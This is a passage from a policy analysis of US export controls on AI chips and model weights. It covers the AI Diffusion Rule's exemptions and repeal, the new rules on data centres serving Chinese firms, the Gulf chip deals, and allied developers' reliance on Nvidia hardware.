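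BIS could also reply, based on its comparison of benefits, that publishing weights helps researchers and small companies, while stealing them helps only the thief and whoever the thief supplies. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but published weights are still just as useful to a hostile government. BIS could add that no open model had reached 10^26 training operations, so the incentive was not yet changing what anyone could download. But the rule was meant to cover the next generation of models, and the incentive would have grown as more labs reached that threshold.

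### Restrictive licences, fine-tuned models and leaks

Many developers release weights under licences that limit what people may do with them. Whether weights legally count as "published" depends on whether people may pass them on. Weights under a licence that forbids redistribution therefore don't count, even if anyone can download them. If such a model were above the threshold, its developer would have needed an export licence or an exception for every foreign download.

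A ban on commercial use is harder to classify. If people may freely copy and share the weights, the ban restricts only how they use them, and the weights are probably published. If it also stops people from selling copies, it restricts one form of dissemination, and a cautious developer would have asked BIS. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that K3 has a modified MIT licence, which lets people download, alter and run the model. According to Digital Applied, the licence of an earlier Kimi model required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Such a requirement does not stop anyone from sharing copies of the weights.

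A developer trying to prevent misuse might well want to restrict who receives copies of the weights. Under the rule, doing so could have made the weights subject to the export control again, so developers above the threshold had a reason to choose the most permissive licence available.

Note 1 also exempts models built from published weights if the additional training uses no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the Note 2 figure, whichever is higher. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the binding text has 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of 10^26.

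Suppose a published model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and Note 2 has not raised the threshold. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. It can keep its version closed and export it without a licence, although a closed model trained from scratch with the same total would need one. A company that adds 3 × 10^25 exceeds the allowance, so its closed version is controlled.

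Few companies would have come near that limit by fine-tuning. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, according to Fortune. In a post quoted by Digital Applied, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the computation came from the Kimi base. Training Kimi K2, which has about 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens would have taken roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Composer 2 started from the later K2.5. Even if K2.5 took twice as much computation to train as K2, Cursor's share would have been about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the allowance, and the whole model would have been far below 10^26.

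The definition of "published" covers technology that is available to the public without restrictions, and does not mention who made it available. Read literally, it would include closed weights that a thief posted on an open website. Their owner could then export them without a licence, and under Note 2 a single theft could exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than the stolen one.

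BIS's own reasoning supports this result, because a licence requirement protects little once everyone has the model. But the owner keeps its copyright and trade-secret claims, which are arguably restrictions on dissemination, and the closing clause of the validated end-user conditions protects only "intentional" publication. The literal reading is still somewhat stronger, because Note 1 does not contain the word "intentional". Weights that a thief sells privately to one buyer are not published on any reading.

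### Training a large model in order to publish it

A second-group lab that wanted to release a very large open-weight model would have met an obstacle at the training stage. Paragraph 7 barred validated operators from training a model covered by 4E091 outside the United States and the first group without BIS's permission. They also could not rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries. A model's weights are unpublished during training, even if the lab has promised to publish them on the day it finishes.

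On a strict reading, a promise to publish made no difference. Note 1 exempted weights that the developer had already published, and the closing clause protected publication, which comes after training. Paragraph 8 also barred a validated operator headquartered in the second group from storing controlled weights at its own facility there. The strict reading fits the rule's purpose too. BIS wanted the largest training runs to take place in low-risk countries, and under a looser reading a lab could announce a plan to publish, finish the training and then withhold the weights.

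A more permissive reading relies on the closing clause, under which no condition may "prevent" intentional publication. A ban on training prevents publication as effectively as a ban on posting the result. Intent to publish has also mattered in export law. According to guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a researcher needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors in the hope of publication, and the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". But that guidance concerned research results that already existed, while paragraph 7 restricted the work of producing such results.

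The strict reading is more convincing, and it makes the exemption narrower than it first appears. A French lab could have trained a model of any size in France and published it. An Emirati lab with validated status could have held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, enough for about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months. But it would have needed BIS's permission to use them for a run that size, unless Note 2 had raised the threshold. The lab could not have avoided this by renting chips from a company in Paris if that company had bought them under the AIA certificate, which contained a similar restriction.

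Paragraph 7 did not bind a lab that bought its chips under an ordinary licence, though the lab would have needed most of its country's cap and BIS could have attached conditions to the licence. For validated operators in the second group, however, BIS had found a way to use chip controls to prevent large open-weight models from being trained, without restricting publication. BIS dropped the rule before any lab could ask which reading BIS would apply.

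## The rule's repeal and the chip controls that remain

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips, country caps and control on closed weights all remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026, though people often date the rule's end to May 2025. On 13 May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS's enforcement officers not to apply it in the meantime. Most of the requirements were due to start two days later. The deadline for the rest, 15 January 2026 according to STR Trade's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, also passed without enforcement. The announcement did not itself amend the regulation, and BIS took another eighteen months to publish the amendment.

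### Eighteen months on paper

During that time an exporter had to read the regulations alongside BIS's statements about which parts it would enforce. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort countries into lettered groups. Countries in A:5 and A:6 qualify for more licence exceptions. The D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5, which includes China, for US arms embargoes.

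On paper, the most powerful AI chips needed a licence or an exception for every foreign country. In July 2026 BIS described what it was actually enforcing, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). There were two requirements:

- A seller needed a licence to ship to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country was also in A:5 or A:6.
- A seller needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company was.

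The Swiss lab that wanted 20,000 H100s could therefore have obtained them without a licence, although the regulations still required one. Its supplier would have been relying on BIS's promise not to enforce that requirement.

BIS introduced the second requirement, on ownership, in November 2023. It prevents a Chinese company from getting around the controls by buying through a subsidiary in another country. By 2025 it shared a paragraph of the regulations with the worldwide requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce, so some companies asked whether BIS had suspended both. On 31 May 2026 BIS answered that the ownership requirement had applied all along. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

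According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department itself created the loophole in May 2025 and left it open for a year, and nobody could tell how many chips had gone through.

BIS has the better legal argument, because the ownership requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and did not depend on it. If BIS is right, every unlicensed sale of this kind during the year was a violation. Yet BIS did not tell data centres to stop using the chips, or suppliers to stop servicing them. That leniency suggests officials knew companies had some reason to read the 2025 announcement differently.

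In July 2026 BIS used the text it had promised to repeal. It moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, which under its enforcement policy would have freed Emirati buyers from the licence requirement for advanced chips. But BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement there, except for buyers it had approved. As long as the requirement stayed in the regulations, BIS could apply it to a country by changing its enforcement policy. It could have done the same to France or Japan without writing a new rule, though it never did.

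### The replacement that never came

In May 2025 the Commerce Department promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Early in 2026 it drafted one that would have tied approval to the size of an order, and approval of the largest orders to investment in the United States, but it then withdrew the draft. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule and would concentrate on other rulemaking.

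Although the draft never took effect, it adds to the evidence that officials of both parties were willing to use chips to obtain things that had little to do with protecting the hardware. The Biden administration had asked approved data-centre operators to change where they invested, and the Trump administration considered asking its largest foreign customers for money. Investment in the United States does not make a chip in another country harder to smuggle, and neither demand concerned what a buyer published.

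### What BIS removed in November 2026, and what it kept

BIS published the formal repeal on 19 November 2026 as one part of a longer rule about Chinese access to chips abroad. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. (The rule refers to "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones referred to AI, because a presidential order changed the official term.)

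Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deletions item by item. For chips, BIS removed:

- the worldwide licence requirement
- the country groups and their caps
- the AIA exception for buyers from the 18 allies
- the low-volume exception
- the validated end-user scheme for data centres

The repeal removed entry 4E091 for model weights, its licence requirement and the foreign direct product rule that treated a data centre as a plant that produces weights. It also deleted the definition of "model weights".

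The exemption for published weights ended too, because the control it applied to no longer existed. This changed little for open-weight labs and more for developers of large closed models. The French lab in the earlier example can now install its model on a Swiss bank's servers without a licence under 4E091, so it no longer has an export-control reason to publish the weights instead. A second-group lab that plans to train and publish a very large model no longer needs BIS's permission for the training run either.

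BIS kept two pieces of the 2025 rule, a decision Morrison Foerster considers a major development. One is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception, which helps companies move controlled chips through the supply chain during production. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The Trump administration therefore dropped most of the Biden administration's restrictions but kept the broad jurisdiction they relied on.

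### The five added countries

The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose these countries because of a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

BIS also said it might respond to a government that tolerates evasion by restricting imports from the country, requiring licences for chips or downgrading the country's status in the export control system. Companies involved could be temporarily banned from receiving US exports or placed on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. These threats show that Washington will put pressure on a whole country over the conduct of firms inside it. However,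 they concern the movement of chips, and BIS did not connect them with anything a lab does with its models.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence in the five countries if the supplier reports the transactions. The first monthly reporting period began on 1 December 2026. Gayed, who writes for investors, sees the exemption as an advantage for American cloud companies over foreign competitors, and he is probably right. A Singaporean lab that wants to own a cluster now needs BIS's approval for the chips. If it rents the same chips in an American company's data centre in Singapore, neither the lab nor the cloud company needs a licence under the new chip requirement.

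That gives Washington less direct control over the lab than a licence would, since nobody at BIS reviews the lab's plans. But it may increase Washington's influence, because more of the region's computing power will belong to US-based companies, which must obey US law.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The new rule keeps much of that position but narrows it considerably, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

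BIS regulates how the chips are used. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

On the assumptions used earlier, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to reach the old 10^26 threshold for closed weights, but just under four months to perform the estimated 3 × 10^24 operations of Kimi K2's pre-training. A threshold equivalent to 760 H100s is low enough to affect a Chinese lab training a good open-weight model, as well as one that rents chips to serve its customers.

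The control applies everywhere, including in the allied countries where ordinary buyers need no licence. Suppose a company runs one data centre in Sweden and another in Finland, and links them so that they share work. It rents 500 H100s at the first site and 400 at the second to the same Chinese-owned customer. Neither site exceeds the threshold, but BIS counts linked data centres together:

- 900 × 15,824 ≈ 14.2 million TPP

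The company needs a licence even if it bought the chips years ago for Swedish customers and took on the Chinese customer later, because the control also covers a change of use after the original export. It also needs one if the chips are built into a European machine, since the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply here.

BIS reviews these applications case by case and does not presume denial. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of such past arrangements are contestable.

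This obligation matters to the argument about release limits because it still applies after a chip is sold, including in countries where the buyer needed no permission to import it. The United States now regulates one thing that a Swedish data-centre operator may do with its own hardware, but still does not regulate what a Swedish lab does with the model it trains there.

### Chips that other companies design

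A country could try to avoid these controls by designing its own AI chip and having a contract manufacturer make it. BIS already told factories to presume that certain advanced processors were controlled data-centre chips, unless the designer or the factory overcame that presumption in one of several specified ways. The November rule leaves fewer ways to do so for designers based in places that need a licence for AI chips. This makes it harder for a company in Singapore or Saudi Arabia, for example, to end its dependence on Nvidia by having its own design made at an advanced factory in a third country. The rule does not restrict French or Japanese designers in the same way.

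The whole rule is interim. It is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold. Morrison Foerster expects how BIS adds up linked data centres to be a main subject of industry's comments.

### Pressure from Congress

Members of Congress pressed for strong chip controls in 2026. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June describes such controls as a bipartisan priority over several administrations, cites the lead the United States and its allies have in advanced chips, and calls for continued updates to the controls.

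John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That is true only of the most advanced chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports of the H200 and similar chips to China. Some members of Congress want to reverse or limit such sales, but a stricter law on sales to China would not by itself give BIS new control over labs in Paris or Tokyo.

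### Who needs a licence in December 2026

The table covers chips of the H100's class and above.

| Destination | Position in the regulations | Is a US licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 allies of the old first group, including France, Canada, Japan and South Korea | No licence requirement by destination | No |
| UAE | Group A:5 since July 2026; previously D:3 and D:4 | Yes, except for government agencies and approved companies |
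| Saudi Arabia | Group D:4 | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Added by name in November 2026 | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies whose suppliers report the transactions |
| China | Group D:5 | Yes; case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, presumption of denial for better ones |

In every row, a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is, and so does a data centre that supplies Chinese companies above the 12 million TPP threshold.

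In July BIS based the UAE's licence requirement for the most powerful chips on the worldwide provision, which it deleted in November. The July arrangement presumably continues, because BIS described the licences for the five added countries as additional to "the current license requirements". Saudi Arabia has had no similar upgrade. Morgan Lewis expected the Emirati rule to become the template if the United States considered comparable treatment for other Gulf countries.

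The US could therefore legally use chip exports as leverage over France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but it would first have to require licences for them. When Mistral buys chips for a data centre in France, its supplier does not normally apply to BIS for a licence, so officials have nowhere to put a condition about publishing weights. The Secretary of Commerce could try to add France to the five countries, but BIS created that power to deal with the diversion of chips. A dispute about open weights is not a diversion risk, so a new rule would be the more natural course.

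The procedure would be quick, because export control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. BIS put both the July and the November rules into force immediately. The obstacle is political, because BIS would have to reimpose on close allies a requirement that the administration had just repealed after their protests, and add a condition that the Biden administration had deliberately left out.

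Officials already decide which Gulf buyers may have the chips and on what terms. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 no longer need licences. To keep that status, they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

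## The chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States has traded AI chips for changes in conduct most openly in the Gulf. Emirati and Saudi companies needed licences for large purchases, so US officials could set terms, and both governments wanted the chips badly enough to negotiate. These deals gave Washington an obvious opportunity to limit what foreign labs publish, if it wanted to use chips for that purpose.

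### G42 gives up Huawei

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. The Chinese company Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. After the New York Times reported on G42's Chinese ties in November 2023, G42 announced that it would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023). Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times at the time that "we cannot work with both sides", referring to the US and China (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

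BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that a leading member of Congress had urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 itself. In February 2024, Xiao said the company had sold all its Chinese investments.

Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between companies despite its name. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with both governments. Nobody has released the text, but Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, pieced together its main terms from public reports:

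- G42 must follow US export control law and check its customers in order to exclude Chinese entities.
- A joint compliance committee meets every quarter.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it does not depend on Emirati courts.

The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. G42 also adopted its own broader policy. According to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), G42 and its affiliates do no business with anyone on the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties.

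Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's deal required G42 to remove its Huawei equipment. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei* cites the New York Times as reporting that it did, while Chavez calls the removal a voluntary decision that went beyond the agreement. G42 announced its break with Huawei four months before Microsoft invested, which gives Chavez's account some support. But G42 expected to lose American technology if it refused, so the decision was voluntary only in a weak sense. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment because it had pushed Huawei out.

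It is harder to say how much G42 gave up. American researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024 report in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* that a G42 representative told them the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. But another G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value.

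The sale of the Chinese holdings was less convincing, because Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e& also kept working with Huawei while owning 40% of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. One senior official told the researchers that the UAE would separate from China on sensitive technology "in that isolated part of our economy".

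American pressure therefore changed the equipment in G42's data centres, at considerable cost, but it is less clear whether it changed who owned the Chinese investments. The US was slow to reward G42. In September 2024 it approved advanced chips for a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would operate, but G42 did not get approval to buy such chips for itself until November 2025, nearly two years after it broke with Huawei.

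### Announced, licensed and delivered chips

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the ten-square-mile campus and operate it with American companies. The first phase was a one-gigawatt data centre.

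The government statements did not give the number of chips. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* attributes the widely repeated figure of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Chavez reports that 100,000 a year were expected to go to G42's own systems and 400,000 to American companies operating in the UAE.

These quantities are far larger than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed. If each chip counts as about three H100s, as in CH++'s calculation for Switzerland, G42's share would equal about 300,000 H100s a year. The rule would have let a validated Emirati operator reach roughly that total in 2027, after three years of growth.

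Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the country's equivalent of G42, which launched in May 2025. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with a first batch of 18,000 GB300s, chips from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Humain and Amazon also announced that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in a separate group of data centres. When Chavez reviewed the deals in October 2025, no government or company had disclosed an export licence for the 18,000 chips.

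Planned and licensed quantities still differed widely. The licensed quantities in the table come from Microsoft and the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. SpaceDaily and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported Humain's later plans.

| Date | Recipient | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Delivered under earlier licences |
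| May 2025 | UAE as a whole | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Reported, preliminary |
| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 GB300s | Announced |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, as GB300s | Licensed |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Licensed, with conditions |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain | Up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years | Announced |
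| 10 July 2026 | G42 and Core42 | No number given | Free of licences until 6 April 2027 |
| October 2026 | Humain | A further 84 megawatts of computing | Announced |

Microsoft counts in A100s, the chip before the H100, which makes its figures look larger than they are. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft's equivalence is based on processing performance, its delivered chips came to about 6,800 H100s and the September licences added about 19,000:

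- 21,500 × 4,992 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 6,800
- 60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 19,000

G42's 35,000 chips were equal to about 106,000 H100s, or twice the country cap in the AI Diffusion Rule, but only about a third of G42's reported annual share. Humain's licence covered about 6% of the 600,000 units it announced the same day.

Deliveries are the hardest to establish. In January 2026 Xiao said that the first chips would bring 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus into operation. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the developer had completed the two buildings for that capacity by 8 December 2026, but this does not show how many of the 35,000 chips are inside them. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported a deployment by Aleria, a smaller Emirati company, in August. The company's expansion included a data centre in the United States, so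 some of those chips may never have needed an export licence.

The July 2026 rule replaced individual licences with a list of approved buyers. Besides G42 and its subsidiary Core42, the Federal Register names eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their subsidiaries and Emirati government agencies are also approved, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Because political officials still decide on each company separately, the government can use approval to bargain with applicants.

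### What the United States asked for

The table sets out the terms that officials announced, together with those that Chavez expected the licences to contain.

| Subject | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Build, finance or invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | No matching requirement announced, though Humain plans data centres in the United States |
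| Security and reporting | "Rigorous" requirements for G42, details unpublished | The same wording for Humain |
| Chinese access | Measures against diversion and checks on customers; licences expected to bar Chinese technology and personnel | Licences expected to contain the same bar |
| Inspection | Licences expected to require activity logs and US inspection rights | The same |
| Operators | American companies to run the campus data centres and offer cloud services | Amazon to run the cloud services in its joint project; Humain to run its own Nvidia data centres |
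| National law | Closer alignment of national security regulations with those of the United States | None announced |
| Publishing model weights | None announced | None announced |

The UAE conceded more than Saudi Arabia on nearly every point where the terms are public. It had started negotiating earlier and wanted more chips. The demand for matching investment resembles the replacement rule that the Commerce Department drafted and withdrew in 2026.

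G42's obligations kept growing after the 2025 deals. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, told Congress that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This monitoring system would let American officials check whether anyone was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. After a meeting the following month, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

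G42's next concession may be ownership. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, because G42's licence-free access to chips expires in April 2027. G42 declined to comment. Selling control to keep buying chips would be a far larger concession than giving up the right to publish a model. American owners could also decide what G42 publishes, even if no export condition covered it.

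TNW argues that each concession has won G42 only temporary permission. That is good evidence that chip leverage can produce repeated demands, but the sequence has other possible explanations. The Federal Register cites the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran, and more than $1 trillion in Emirati investment in the United States. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, notes that four days before the 2025 inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. It raises the possibility that the investment bought favourable decisions, including access to chips. Helberg rejected that suggestion, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

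Whether or not that allegation is true, Emirati money gives the UAE some leverage too. Chavez warns that American AI companies could come to depend on Gulf finance and that Gulf investors could influence US export decisions. A government with that leverage can refuse some conditions that a small lab with no money to invest would have to accept.

### The search for a condition on weights

The published terms contain no limit on releasing model weights. The Commerce Department's press release on the campus covers customer checks, diversion and American operators. Its summary of the agreement behind the campus, the *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, mentions security standards, investment and a joint working group. The November 2025 authorisations mention security and reporting. The July 2026 rule sets conditions on who may receive chips, but not on what the recipients publish.

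Reports about the 2024 Microsoft agreement do mention model weights, but the concern was theft of a closed American model, not whether an Emirati lab could give away its own. Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a secure area that would isolate its advanced chips and model weights from the rest of G42's data centre.

The closest thing in the public record to a condition on publishing models is a general promise. Microsoft said the 2024 agreement committed both companies to the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI" and to complying with laws on responsible AI. It would be a stretch to read a duty not to publish a dangerous model into those words, because the agreement is between two companies and no American law at the time prohibited such a release.

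The deals could contain a secret limit on publishing model weights. The assurance agreement is unpublished, and the Commerce Department did not spell out the security and reporting conditions for G42 and Humain. When the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025, the White House told a reporter that it had no further details to give, according to Kelley. There would be little reason to hide such a limit, however, since the developers would reveal it when they stopped publishing.

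### What Gulf developers released

Most of the Gulf's well-known open-weight models come from three organisations. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, makes the K2 series, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority created ALLaM, an Arabic model that Humain later took over.

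| Release | Model | Developer | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | TII | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | TII | TII's own, with limits on selling access to the model |
| May 2024 | K2-65B | MBZUAI and partners | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | TII | TII's own |
| Early 2025 | ALLaM 7B preview | Saudi data and AI authority | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | TII | TII's own |
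| September 2025 | K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | Apache 2.0 |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R | TII | TII's own |
| January 2026 | K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially. TII's own licences are based on it but add rules on acceptable use.

The timing of two open-weight releases suggests that American officials did not object to them. TII released Falcon-H1 within a week of the ceremony for the Abu Dhabi campus, while the two governments still had to settle the security terms. K2 Think is better evidence, because G42 helped to launch it in September 2025, when the company was still waiting for permission to buy advanced chips. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 of them about ten weeks later, though it could have withheld approval if officials had disliked the release.

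K2 Think was also built on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chavez expected the chip licences to prohibit Chinese technology, and G42 had scrapped Chinese servers worth a large sum to satisfy Washington. Yet G42 still got its approval despite the use of Chinese weights. American officials seem to have worried much more about Chinese companies getting access to the chips than about which models Emirati researchers used or gave away.

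G42 has since become a public advocate of open models. In July 2026, less than three weeks after BIS freed it from individual licences, it joined an alliance for open and secure AI that Nvidia had started. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Xiao as saying, "Frontier open models are essential." G42's access to chips would expire within nine months, so it is unlikely to have said this if it thought Washington objected. None of the American statements on the chip deals contains such an objection.

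Saudi Arabia fits the pattern less well. In August 2025, Humain launched a larger version of ALLaM, with 34 billion parameters, through its own chat service. A commercial motive for this choice is more likely than American pressure, since Humain was a new company with a product to sell. Humain received its chip authorisation three months later, but no public evidence connects the choice to its application for chips.

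The Gulf releases show that developers in countries dependent on US licences could publish weights without losing access to chips, but not that the United States would tolerate the release of a much more powerful model. Falcon 180B, the largest model in the table, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the formula in the AI Diffusion Rule, that is about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold at which BIS had proposed to control closed weights, so officials had little reason to use their leverage to stop its release.

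The releases also don't show how a Gulf lab would respond if the United States asked it to stop publishing. G42 might well agree, because it makes its money from computing and services and could lose less by promising not to publish than it did by scrapping servers for Microsoft. TII and MBZUAI would have more to lose, because their open models did much to make them known abroad. The July 2026 rule does not name either of them. If BIS does not count them as government agencies, they would have to apply for approval to buy the most advanced chips themselves, which would give American officials an opportunity to ask them to stop publishing.

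## How much allied open-weight developers depend on US-controlled chips

The first premise of the argument from chips to weights is that allied developers depend on chips the United States controls. Most well-known open-weight labs outside China train on Nvidia's chips, which supports the premise, but how soon a cut-off would affect them depends on whether they own or rent those chips. A lab that owns several thousand could carry on for years, while a lab that rents them could lose access in a day.

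### Four kinds of dependence

A developer can depend on American chips in four ways:

- It may need new chips, either to replace old machines or to train larger models than before. A cut-off stops this supply at once.
- It may rely on chips already installed in its own data centre. These keep running after a cut-off. The developer loses them slowly, as they break down and as newer chips elsewhere make them uncompetitive.
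- It may rent computing from a cloud company. If that company is American, a government order could end access as soon as the company closes the account. A foreign cloud company might comply too, in order to keep buying chips.
- It may need US software and repair. Nvidia's chips run on Nvidia's own drivers and on CUDA, its programming system. A machine doesn't stop when the updates and spare parts do, but its faults become harder to fix.

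### What the developers use

The table gives one open-weight model for each developer. Estimates of training operations use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Mistral's, which is based on the number of chips. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. Mistral and Cohere published the details of their own models. A dash means no reliable public figure exists.

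| Developer | Open-weight model | Training chips | Location and owner | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwells | Mistral's own data centres in Europe | Up to about 3.5 × 10^25 in 90 days |
| Cohere, Canada | Command A+, May 2026 | — | Rents some computing in Ontario from CoreWeave | 1.5 × 10^23 per trillion tokens |
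| Black Forest Labs, Germany | FLUX.2, November 2025 | — | — | — |
| Upstage, one of the South Korean national-model teams | Solar Open 100B, January 2026 | Nvidia B200s | — | About 1.4 × 10^24 |
| National Institute of Informatics, Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | Nvidia H100s | Rented cloud servers | About 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Swiss universities and national supercomputing centre | Apertus 1.5 70B, October 2026 | Up to 4,096 Nvidia Grace Hoppers | Lugano, publicly owned | About 7.6 × 10^24, including the first version |
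| TII, UAE | Falcon-H1R, January 2026 | Nvidia A100s for the larger Falcon 180B | Rented from Amazon for Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B |
| MBZUAI with G42, UAE | K2 Think V2, January 2026 | — | — | About 5 × 10^24 |
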